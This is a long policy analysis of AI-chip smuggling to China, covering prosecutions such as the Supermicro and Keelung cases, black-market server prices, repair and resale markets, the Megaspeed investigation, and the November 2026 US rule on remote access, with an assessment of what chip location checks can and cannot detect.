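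Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The court is to sentence Sun in September 2027. According to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), Liaw has pleaded not guilty and has left Supermicro's board, while Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, said in August 2026 that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

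An inspector who reads serial numbers from stickers cannot confirm that the stickers are on real servers. The dummy servers could not have signed a reply to a digital challenge, but the inspector would have had to time the reply to rule out a real server answering from China. Someone honest would also have had to run the test and act on the result. Better equipment does not solve that problem, as the prosecutors' account of the friendly auditor illustrates.

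### When the seller checks the buyer

Six days after the Supermicro charges, the Justice Department announced a case in which the alleged smugglers never received the servers. Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly began planning in May 2023 to buy servers in the name of Thai companies and send them to China. In October 2023 English ordered 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, from a Californian hardware company for about $170 million. He signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China and later paid more than $20 million towards the order.

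The checks continued after the certificate. When English asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email discussion of a compliance review, the seller noticed that Zheng's company was in China and that nobody from the supposed Thai buyer was on the list. The chip designer then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The deal fell through, as did an attempt in April 2024 to order another 500 servers through a second Thai company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle*. Prosecutors have charged all three with conspiracy. Their evidence includes a message in which Zheng allegedly told Kelly not to mention China because it would attract the U.S. government's attention.

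CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* links the order to Supermicro servers. Nvidia told CRN the case showed that "our due diligence process works well", since the buyers had received no chips from it. The checks did work in this case, but the buyers' mistakes helped, and a company can point only to the attempts it noticed.

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. The defendants included an Nvidia manager and two former Supermicro employees, whose companies were supposed to be checking for smuggling. This was the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker over alleged illegal exports, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

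According to the paperwork, the servers would stay in Taiwan. Prosecutors say 74 reached China, carrying nearly 600 chips at eight per server. Fifty went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. Authorities stopped the remaining 56, which are still in Taiwan. The route figures come from ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026), an Associated Press report.

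Keelung prosecutors also said a safeguard should have prevented this, because company staff must visit the customer for any sale of more than eight high-end servers. The prosecutors called the Nvidia manager the key figure, responsible for authorising the release of the chips, and are seeking the maximum five-year sentence for the manager and three others. Some defendants allegedly created fake websites and false information to get past the controls. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations.

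Eight of the nine face charges of forgery and breach of trust, and the ninth is accused of siphoning money from a distributor (Stan, 2026, *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*). No court has found that the Nvidia manager did anything wrong. But the Keelung and Supermicro allegations both concern people inside the supply chain, against whom a signed certificate or a well-designed checklist offers less protection. By October 2026, US officials had reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on its buyers (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*).

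### What the cases have in common

In each of the main cases, someone allegedly lied about who would receive the chips or where they would go. Most routes ran through Southeast Asia, though chips also moved through Hong Kong and Japan. The sellers were often legitimate businesses, and the smugglers had to answer their questions convincingly before they could ship anything.

The alleged deceptions involved documents, labels, people and boxes. Stan notes that the Keelung case involves no hacking or counterfeit chips. In its releases on the Houston, Supermicro and Thailand cases, the Justice Department does not allege that anyone altered a chip's circuits or firmware. This supports the argument for location checks, since a correct reading of a server's location would have contradicted the false papers. But the cases provide little evidence of how well such a check would withstand attack, because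 the smugglers had no reason to attack a location function that their chips did not enforce.

The dollar amounts in the court cases are not comparable. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) adds four of them to get about $974 million in chips and servers, but that total includes payments in one case, attempted exports in another, and only a few weeks of alleged diversion in a third.

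| Case | Alleged period | Main figure | What the figure measures | Latest reported legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida and Alabama | September 2023 to November 2025 | More than $3.8 million | Payments from China | Charges against four people, November 2025 |
| Houston (Operation Gatekeeper) | October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million | Chips exported, plus attempts | Guilty pleas by Hsu and Hao Global; charges against Gong and Yuan |
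| Supermicro | 2024 to 2025 | At least $510 million | Servers diverted in a few weeks of 2025 | Guilty plea by Sun; not-guilty plea by Liaw; Chang at large |
| Thailand | From May 2023 | About $170 million | One order, never completed | Charges against three people, March 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | Not stated | 130 servers | 74 sent to China and 56 stopped | Charges against nine people, August 2026 |
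| Earthmade | 2023 to 2024 | More than $300 million | Servers sent to China | Charges against Lui, October 2026 |

EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five American cases by 1 December 2026. It mentions guilty pleas, judgments and one decision to exclude key evidence, so prosecutors' initial figures may change as the cases proceed. EconoTimes does not identify the case for every ruling.

### Estimates of the whole trade

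The most widely quoted estimate is from Grunewald and Fist's 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Their middle estimate for 2024 is 140,000 chips, the figure the CAIS Action Fund cites, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The fund values the 140,000 chips at $5 billion to $7 billion, which is five to seven times Dennis's total from four cases covering several years.

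Some of that difference is expected, given how prosecutions work. Investigators must discover a shipment, then collect enough evidence to prove who arranged it and that those people knew it was illegal. American courts cannot reach some suspects and most final buyers. Prosecutors may also charge only the part of a scheme they can document best.

Charges also come long after the alleged smuggling. Lui's alleged exports ended in 2024, but the indictment came in September 2026, more than two years after the first Thai order. The American cases made public so far are therefore mostly about 2023 to 2025, and a change in smuggling during 2026 might not appear in court for some time.

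Public trade and procurement records yield a much smaller count. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers had bundled the chips into larger contracts, and most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry.

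C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, which is close to the price of one server in Lui's alleged order of 27. The C4ADS report also covers the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, but that figure does not measure smuggling.

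C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. Its procurement search covered about six months, and it counted chips only where a document named them, so it would miss H100s described as computer parts. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that $510 million worth of servers went to China in a few weeks, about 38 times the value of all the shipments C4ADS found over three years.

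Public records show that restricted chips reached Chinese institutions, but any national total has to include an estimate of what the records leave out. A low count in these records is therefore weak evidence that little smuggling takes place, and also weak evidence for any particular larger number.

Researchers usually have to start with what they can observe, such as court cases, trade data or a distributor's sales, and make assumptions about the rest. A single assumption can change an estimate by tens of thousands of chips. The CAIS Action Fund's figures imply a value of roughly $36,000 to $50,000 per chip. At those prices, the $510 million that prosecutors say went to China in the Supermicro case represents about 10,000 to 14,000 chips. If all $2.5 billion of Company-1's purchases went there, the number would be 50,000 to 70,000.

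The calculation is rough, because a server's price includes more than its chips. An A100 and a B300 each count as one chip, but the B300 is far more powerful, so smuggled computing power could rise even if the number of smuggled chips fell. Imports into Malaysia may supply a real Malaysian data centre, and treating them all as diversion would inflate the total. Adding cases from news reports to an estimate from trade data may count the same shipment twice.

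The court cases show that smuggling involves more than a few chips in suitcases, but they are weak evidence of whether the trade amounts to tens of thousands of chips a year or several hundred thousand. The difference matters a good deal in deciding whether a costly new chip design is justified, but little in deciding whether an inexpensive location check is.

### Nvidia's changing account

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. According to the later Supermicro indictment, at least $510 million worth of servers went to China in the weeks up to the middle of that month. Huang may have been honestly describing what Nvidia knew, but his statement was poor evidence of whether chips were being diverted.

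Nvidia was still sceptical in December 2025, when it called reports of such smuggling schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. Hsu had by then pleaded guilty in Houston. After the Thailand charges in March 2026, the company put more emphasis on its success in stopping suspicious buyers.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) that Huang now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused him of repeatedly lying to justify sales to China. The committee's chair, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all its relevant records, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

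Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026), but lawmakers indicated they would continue their investigation.

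## Resale, repair and second-hand chips

The court cases mostly concern new servers being exported for the first time, but an AI chip may change owners several times after that. US export law still applies after each transfer, and any function built into the silicon stays with the chip, but a contract between Nvidia and its customer binds only those two parties.

### An open market

Buying, selling and repairing restricted Nvidia chips is legal in China, according to the Reuters report *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Sellers there therefore have little reason to hide from their own government.

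Gamers Nexus, which normally reviews parts for gaming PCs, spent three weeks following the trade through Hong Kong, mainland China and Taiwan. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes its meetings with middlemen, users and repairers. The team also bought a smuggled graphics processor, according to its Online Journalism Awards entry, *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market*. Gamers Nexus's editor, Steve Burke, told ChinaTalk in the interview *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China* that restricted models were all over the trading site Alibaba. One trader didn't know which cards the United States restricted and was baffled to hear that a card on open sale was one of them.

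Most of the people Burke filmed were small operators. Burke also recalled seeing much larger Grace Blackwell systems at a testing firm in Taiwan, where staff said the systems would go to a customer in China. The firm did not allow filming, so this rests on Burke's account. The investigation is good evidence that the trade is routine, but it did not measure how large the trade is.

Restricted chips were still on sale in late November 2026. Buyers in Shenzhen only had to ask the right person to find them, Ferreira reported in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (2026). Outside China, sellers were offering thousands of B300s after the new US rule on remote access, according to Stan in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (2026). Those chips had been meant for data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies.

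### What a $3 million server shows

A B300 server costs about $550,000 from the factory in the United States, according to *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志). Sellers in Shenzhen were asking 5.5 million to 7 million yuan (roughly $0.8 million to $1 million) in April 2026 and more than 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million) by 10 October. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, gave a black-market price of $2.8 million in early November. Later that month Ferreira reported prices of up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. On 3 December 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, cited a South China Morning Post figure of $3 million.

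Such a premium suggests that the controls make B300s scarce in China. If they were easy to import, competition would push the price down towards the American one. The premium also reflects risks, including seizure, fraud and a change in the law. President Trump has said the United States might allow Blackwell sales to China within two or three years. Those sales could wipe out much of the value of a server bought for $3 million today.

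Prices are much weaker evidence of how many servers are sold. They would rise if smugglers brought in fewer servers, but also if supply stayed the same and more companies wanted to buy. Both may have happened in November, when the remote-access rule pushed some customers who had rented computing abroad to look for it inside China.

Asking prices also don't show that any chips were sold. Caijing followed a broker, Zhou Zijie, who spent nearly two months looking for B300s in Shenzhen without completing a deal. One evening Zhou joined 40 or 50 people outside a hotel where an owner of B300s was supposedly staying, and found they were all middlemen. When dozens of brokers advertise the same few machines, counting the advertisements greatly exaggerates the stock. By early December, resellers in Shenzhen were saying they had no B300s left and buyers had to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s.

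Rents are a useful check on these quotes. A B300 rented for $7.19 an hour in the United States in late November. If that is the rate for one chip, an eight-chip server in constant use would earn about $504,000 a year before electricity and other costs. At that rate, the server would earn back its American price in just over a year, and a price of $3 million in about six years. A buyer paying $3 million must expect much higher rents in China or have a strong reason to own the machine.

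Smugglers profit from the premium. Someone who bought servers for $550,000 and sold them for $3 million could lose four out of five and still recover the purchase cost, though not the other expenses. At April's prices, losing half the servers would have meant a loss. Seizures make smuggling riskier, but they also raise the price of the servers that get through, which partly offsets the deterrent. Location checks would therefore deter smuggling only if they raised the risk more than the reward.

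### Repairs without the manufacturer

Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. Elsewhere it usually replaces faulty chips under a warranty that normally lasts three years. The company told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically".

By July 2025, about a dozen Chinese firms were repairing advanced Nvidia chips, according to BNN Bloomberg. One Shenzhen business had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before it took on AI chips in late 2024. It was handling up to 500 of them a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. A second firm could repair up to 200 a month, for about a tenth of a chip's original price.

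People in the industry said that a chip generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair. If the two firms worked at full capacity all year, they would repair 8,400 chips, which implies roughly 17,000 to 42,000 in service. This range is not an estimate of smuggling, because the firms supplied the figures themselves and Nvidia had sold the A100 for more than two years before the United States restricted it. But a repair trade of this size suggests that China has more than a few restricted chips.

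Repair also keeps the supply from shrinking. Burke told ChinaTalk that the failed part is usually a cheap component on the circuit board, sometimes one costing three cents, and rarely the processor itself. Withholding official service makes a smuggled chip more expensive and less reliable but doesn't make it unusable.

### Gaming cards and old servers

Some of the chips used for AI in China came from gaming products. The RTX 4090, a high-end Nvidia gaming card, is fast enough to fall under the export controls. According to Burke and Benson, Nvidia released a version for China in December 2023, the RTX 4090D, which it said complied with the rules and was about 5% slower in demanding games.

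Chinese workshops have also rebuilt ordinary 4090s for AI servers. The hardware site TechPowerUp reports that they move the processor and memory to a Chinese-made board with a slimmer cooler, so that several cards fit side by side. So many workshops did this that discarded coolers and empty boards flooded the second-hand market. A control would remain after such a rebuild only if it were part of the processor.

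Most tracking proposals suit consumer cards poorly, because shops sell the cards to individuals, who resell them through classified advertisements without telling the manufacturer. A rule covering every powerful gaming card would burden many people to find a few exporters. Exempting the cards would weaken controls less than it might seem, because they are a poor substitute for data-centre chips in large training runs. They are still useful for smaller jobs. One professor told Burke that a slower device only meant waiting another day or two for a result.

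Old data-centre chips are a bigger gap. In June 2026 the price of five-year-old A100 servers in China tripled to as much as $82,000, according to *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026). A data centre elsewhere that replaces its A100s may therefore get its highest offers from China, through a broker. The original supplier has no particular reason to be monitoring the chips by then.

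Some chips may never have had a first sale. Burke found an accelerator at a university that appeared to combine parts from defective units or spares. Factories in China assemble many of Nvidia's boards, and Burke doubts that anyone can account for everything they reject. Records that begin with the first customer would miss these chips.

### The chips already in use

New hardware features do not help with chips already in service. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that location checks would need either newly made chips or a second processor added beside existing ones. IAPS thinks software alone would be enough, but it aims to help catch smugglers, whereas Scher and Thiergart want a check that a well-resourced government could not fake.

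Even if an update works on old chips, someone has to install it. A cloud company in Texas will install it if the law requires it, but someone holding a smuggled H100 in Shenzhen has a strong reason not to.

To estimate how long the older chips would matter, suppose that sales double every year, every chip works for exactly five years, and all chips sold from this year on have a new feature. Sales in the previous four years were 100,000, 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000, and this year's are 1.6 million. At the end of the year, 3.1 million chips are working, and 1.5 million of them lack the feature. The last column shows the results if sales had stayed level.

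| End of | Working chips | Chips without the feature | Share without it | Share if sales were level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3.1 million | 1.5 million | 48% | 80% |
| Year 2 | 6.2 million | 1.4 million | 23% | 60% |
| Year 3 | 12.4 million | 1.2 million | 10% | 40% |

Old chips' share of the total falls quickly because so many new chips are added, while the number of old chips hardly falls. After three years there are still 1.2 million old chips, more than eight times the middle estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. They would be weaker than new models, so their share of total computing power would be lower than their share of chips.

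When sales are growing this fast, a delay leaves many more chips without the feature. If the feature needed a new chip design and arrived two years later, 6 million chips would lack it at the end of year three instead of 1.2 million.

The worldwide share is also a poor guide to the share in China. Smugglers would prefer chips without the feature, and if the checks kept all new chips out, every smuggled chip in China would be an old one. The jump in A100 prices suggests that buyers will buy old hardware when they can't get anything better. Location checks could therefore limit China to ageing chips while providing almost no information about the chips already there.

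### Keeping track of later owners

IAPS suggests combining location checks with a central registry of chips. Suppose a data centre in Johor sells 500 H100s to a company in Jakarta. The seller would report the sale, the buyer would confirm it, and the chips would have to respond to a location check from Jakarta within a few weeks. If they didn't, officials would know which two companies to ask. Without the registry, officials might see only that 500 chips had stopped responding from Johor.

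A registry can include chips that have no location function, since they have serial numbers and inspectors can visit them. Scher and Thiergart propose locating chips at a starting date, either through declarations and inspections or by watching the factories, and then monitoring them. They list tracking existing chips among the tasks that have to begin early. Each year of delay adds more resales that will have to be traced later.

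A registry is weak because owners supply much of its information. A shell company that can produce a false lease can also register a false address, and the dummy servers in the Supermicro case had serial numbers. Smugglers can also leave a sale unreported. The registry would be most accurate for honest companies, which would do most of the paperwork and might not want a government or a competitor to know how many chips they own. A registry would still narrow the search, because a smuggler would have to keep up a false entry for years instead of deceiving an exporter once.

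Another proposal would require each seller to bind the buyer by contract to keep the location check running and to report any further sale. This works only while everyone in the chain keeps to the contract. Some Chinese buyers of B300s already try something similar. A purchase contract seen by Caijing required the seller to pay 30% of the price if it sold the promised servers to someone else. Zhou explained that such clauses fail because a seller who had agreed to deliver a server for 7 million yuan might find that it was worth 13 million on arrival. After paying the penalty of 2.1 million, the seller would still gain 3.9 million yuan by breaking the contract.

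The same arithmetic applies to a duty not to sell to China. A server sells for about $2.45 million more in China than in America, so even a penalty equal to its full American price would leave the seller $1.9 million of the difference, before other costs. The threat of prison is a stronger deterrent, but only for owners whom American or allied courts can reach. The creditors of a bankrupt data centre may care only about getting the highest bid.

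Nvidia could instead offer warranty cover and technical support only to registered owners. This would give lawful buyers a reason to report resales, and a support request for an unregistered chip could give investigators a lead. It would put little pressure on owners in China, who already do without Nvidia's service and can pay a local firm a few thousand dollars for a repair. The warranty also normally ends after three years, when many chips are only starting to reach the second-hand market. Restricting security updates to registered owners could extend the incentive, but an honest second owner with incomplete paperwork might then be denied updates, leaving a lawful data centre vulnerable to attack.

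## Renting restricted chips from abroad

A registry that recorded every resale would still not capture remote access. If a data centre in Malaysia keeps its B300s where it promised to and rents them to a developer in Hangzhou, there is no resale to report and no shipment for customs to stop.

### How rental works, and why it was lawful

The customer connects to the data centre's servers over the internet and uploads programs and data. The chips do the calculations, and the customer downloads the results. If the customer is training an AI model, the main result is a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights, which the customer can copy home and use to run the model on other hardware.

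A cluster in Kuala Lumpur can train a model for a company in Hangzhou about as well as for a local one. The chips need fast links to each other, but the customer only has to send instructions and collect results.

Some customers rent a single chip for an hour, while others lease a whole cluster for years. In the larger deals, the customer may run nearly all the software, while the operator supplies the building, electricity and repairs. The operator knows who is paying but may know very little about what the chips are computing.

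US export law was written for goods, software and technical information that cross a border or change hands. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, by the law firm Wiley, BIS therefore advised in January 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. BIS similarly held that a company could let foreigners use a program on an American server without exporting it, as long as they could not download the program or receive controlled technology.

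Ownership of the data centre mattered, however. Since November 2023 BIS has required a licence to supply restricted chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are going to another country. If two data centres in Johor had identical servers and the same Chinese customers, but one belonged to a Malaysian family and the other to a company in Shenzhen, only the Shenzhen company's chips would have needed a licence. A Chinese owner who wanted to avoid the licence therefore had a reason to present a local company as the owner.

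There is no reliable count of the chips Chinese companies rented this way, but Stan's report of thousands of B300s up for resale after the November 2026 rule suggests the business was large.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing, was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg and New York Times reports cited by C4ADS (2026). Its $4.6 billion of imports would amount to about 90,000 to 130,000 chips at the rough prices implied by the CAIS Action Fund's figures. No authority has publicly established that any of these chips went to China, but whether they did could noticeably change estimates of the whole smuggling trade.

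Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming business. According to Thairath Online, it then changed owners twice. About five months after the first US chip controls, 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. In November 2023 that company sold it to a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, now Megaspeed's chief executive. Four days later Megaspeed became an official Nvidia cloud partner.

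Megaspeed's reported imports were worth about 800 times the $5.7 million in cash it had at the end of 2023. Data centre companies often borrow heavily or use customers' advance payments to buy equipment, but Megaspeed did not explain where its money came from. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed had quickly bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, mostly from the US branch of a Chinese company. Times reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office on a weekday found two employees.

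If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent, supplying it with restricted chips would have required a licence even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. C4ADS traced the company's ownership and concluded only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

The evidence about where the chips are is also incomplete. US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its disclosed data centres seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw on its visits, according to Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. The chips that Nvidia did not see could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or in buildings it did not visit.

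The US and Singapore have been investigating Megaspeed for well over a year. A joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice Departments, reported in The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), describes the American investigation. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company in person and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. In October 2025 Tom Cotton, the Senate sponsor of the Chip Security Act, also asked Commerce to investigate Megaspeed and its ownership, in a letter released by his office.

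Singapore is investigating possible breaches of its own law. The Ministry of Home Affairs says in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that police and customs began their investigation in February 2025 with suspected false declarations about server purchases. Singapore objects to companies using fraud to get around other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does not enforce those controls, so a company could break US export rules without committing an offence in Singapore.

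Police there found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the suspected declarations, but they warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. The government also barred her from returning. As of mid-November 2026, Megaspeed and six other people were still under investigation.

The case drew much more attention because of her connection to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. He resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports that they had had an affair, but Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. Some US authorities suspect that she had ties to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. The reported relationship matters to the inquiries because it raises questions about how carefully Nvidia vetted Megaspeed and whether she received confidential information. Jensen Huang says he does not believe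 he ever gave her any.

Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to take a census of its chips and review its compliance with export controls, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed says probing chip export practices after Nvidia scandal* (2026). Location checks, if they worked, could have made that census much quicker, but they would not have shown who had been using the chips.

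Nvidia stresses that it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, before the government required it to. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) notes that Commerce had asked for the sales records only a month earlier. Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chair, has asked Commerce for a list of all such letters since January 2025. If officials suspected Megaspeed in 2024 and never formally warned its main supplier, they share responsibility for the later sales.

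On 1 December Jensen Huang gave an 11-hour interview to two House committees. His prepared statement said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. According to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang conceded during the interview that some Nvidia chips had been diverted there, though he was speaking of Nvidia's chips in general. The committee's Republican majority said that Huang could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made, or why it had stopped selling.

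On 23 November BIS added Megaspeed and six related firms to its Entity List, a trade blacklist (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026). Anyone supplying them with items covered by US export rules now needs a licence, which BIS will probably refuse. In the listing, BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The next day Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country's investigation would continue (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026).

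The listing restricts future supplies to Megaspeed, but it does not bring back any chips that may have gone to China or disable those the company still has.

### The rule in force since 19 November 2026

In mid-November, while the Megaspeed affair was dominating the news, BIS announced a rule on remote access that aims to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to avoid the limits on shipping chips to China. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the term US regulations now use for artificial intelligence, under an executive order.)

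The rule still regulates the supply of chips and does not treat renting them out as an export, but whether a licence is needed now also depends on whom the chips will serve. An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant amount of computing power to a company from a listed country. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot safely ignore obvious warning signs.

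The listed countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China and Hong Kong. A company registered in Singapore still counts as Chinese for this purpose if its ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing.

"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. BIS also uses TPP for single chips. An H200 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), or 95 servers with eight chips each. This is less than 1% of the chips in a leading developer's training cluster, according to O'Gara and colleagues. A university group or a small start-up could still do a lot with 760 H200s.

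Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together if a network lets them share work as a unified whole. Splitting one cluster between two buildings therefore does not double the allowance. The firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects in the public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a data centre in Jakarta buys 2,000 H200s for Indonesian banks and a year later wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese developer. It would need a licence for the change, and so would a later owner who had no part in the original purchase. Data centres already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions".

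BIS will consider these applications case by case, whereas applications to ship a B300 to China face a presumption of denial. A Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting permission to use a B300 in Malaysia than to own one at home, depending on how many licences BIS grants.

Commercial recommender systems are exempt. These programs choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. The Bureau of Industry and Security says they do not pose the same threat to national security. It is concerned about models that could help with espionage, cyberattacks or weapons development.

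A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence under this part, but would need one to serve a Chinese customer above the threshold.

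Exporters and data centres must investigate their customers, including whether people in the listed countries own or control them, directly or indirectly. BIS also warns governments that tolerating evasion could lead to consequences such as import restrictions and tighter limits on chip sales. This gives Singapore a reason to help enforce the policy, though its own law does not require it to.

In the rule, BIS also makes claims about whether earlier data centre deals were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. A company that relied on the 2009 advice may find that BIS now reads the old rules differently. The rental restriction is a regulation, so BIS could relax it without a vote in Congress, just as it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. The chip bills that lawmakers hope to attach to the annual defence bill had not become law by early December.

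### Rented chips compared with smuggled ones

Even if the United States does not want Chinese companies to own restricted chips, there are reasons to let them rent some. An operator can end a customer's access in minutes, but the US government cannot remotely switch off an ordinary H100 in Shenzhen. The operator also has contracts, payment records and login records that investigators may be able to obtain. When chips are smuggled, people outside the deal may not know who the final customer is.

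Rental also reduces the demand for smuggled chips. With $3 million, a company could rent an eight-chip B300 server for about six years at the American rate, or buy one smuggled server in Shenzhen without a warranty. Few companies would choose the smuggled server if they could rent freely. The November rule has already pushed some companies to look for chips inside China, so smuggling may replace some of the rentals that the rule stops.

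The main argument against allowing rental is that cutting off a customer does not undo work already done. A developer that rents a cluster for three months leaves with a trained model, which it can copy and keep using. If the concern is what a Chinese company could do with a particular model, the operator's power to end the contract is useful only before training finishes. That power is more useful against a company that needs rented chips every day to run a service.

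The records may also be less helpful than they seem. The customer named in the contract may be a reseller or a shell company, and an operator that earns most of its income from one client has little reason to question that client closely. American investigators may need a foreign government's help to obtain the records. Before November 2026, US export rules placed no general duty on operators to find out whether a customer was Chinese, since serving one was usually legal.

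Licensed rental could keep some of the advantages. BIS could approve a named customer for a fixed amount of computing and require the operator to keep records and end access on request. BIS would then know more about that customer than about any buyer of smuggled chips. If it refused nearly every application, customers would have more reason to turn to smugglers, whom BIS can't supervise. The rule's case-by-case policy permits either approach, and by early December it was too soon to know which BIS would take.

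### What a location check cannot detect

A rented chip passes a location check because it is at its registered location. The examples below assume a perfectly accurate check on 1,000 H200s registered to a data centre in Johor.

| Situation | Result of the location check | What could reveal a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian companies use the chips | In Johor | There is no problem |
| A Chinese developer rents all of them without the operator having a licence | In Johor | Checks on the customer |
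| The data centre secretly belongs to a Chinese company | In Johor | Checks on the owner |
| Someone has moved the chips to Shenzhen | Not in Johor, or no reply | The location check |

Better chips or more landmark servers would not change the second and third rows. Location checks are still useful, although some critics conclude that they are pointless. An operator could otherwise send chips to Shenzhen and claim that they were still serving customers in Johor. Once a check establishes that the chips are in Johor, investigators can concentrate on who owns and uses them.

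To check a customer, an operator asks for company registration documents, finds out who ultimately owns the company, and looks at where the money comes from. If the customer resells computing, the operator also has to check who buys it from the customer, because the rule covers indirect access. Chinese buyers of licensed H200s already have to run such checks under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register.

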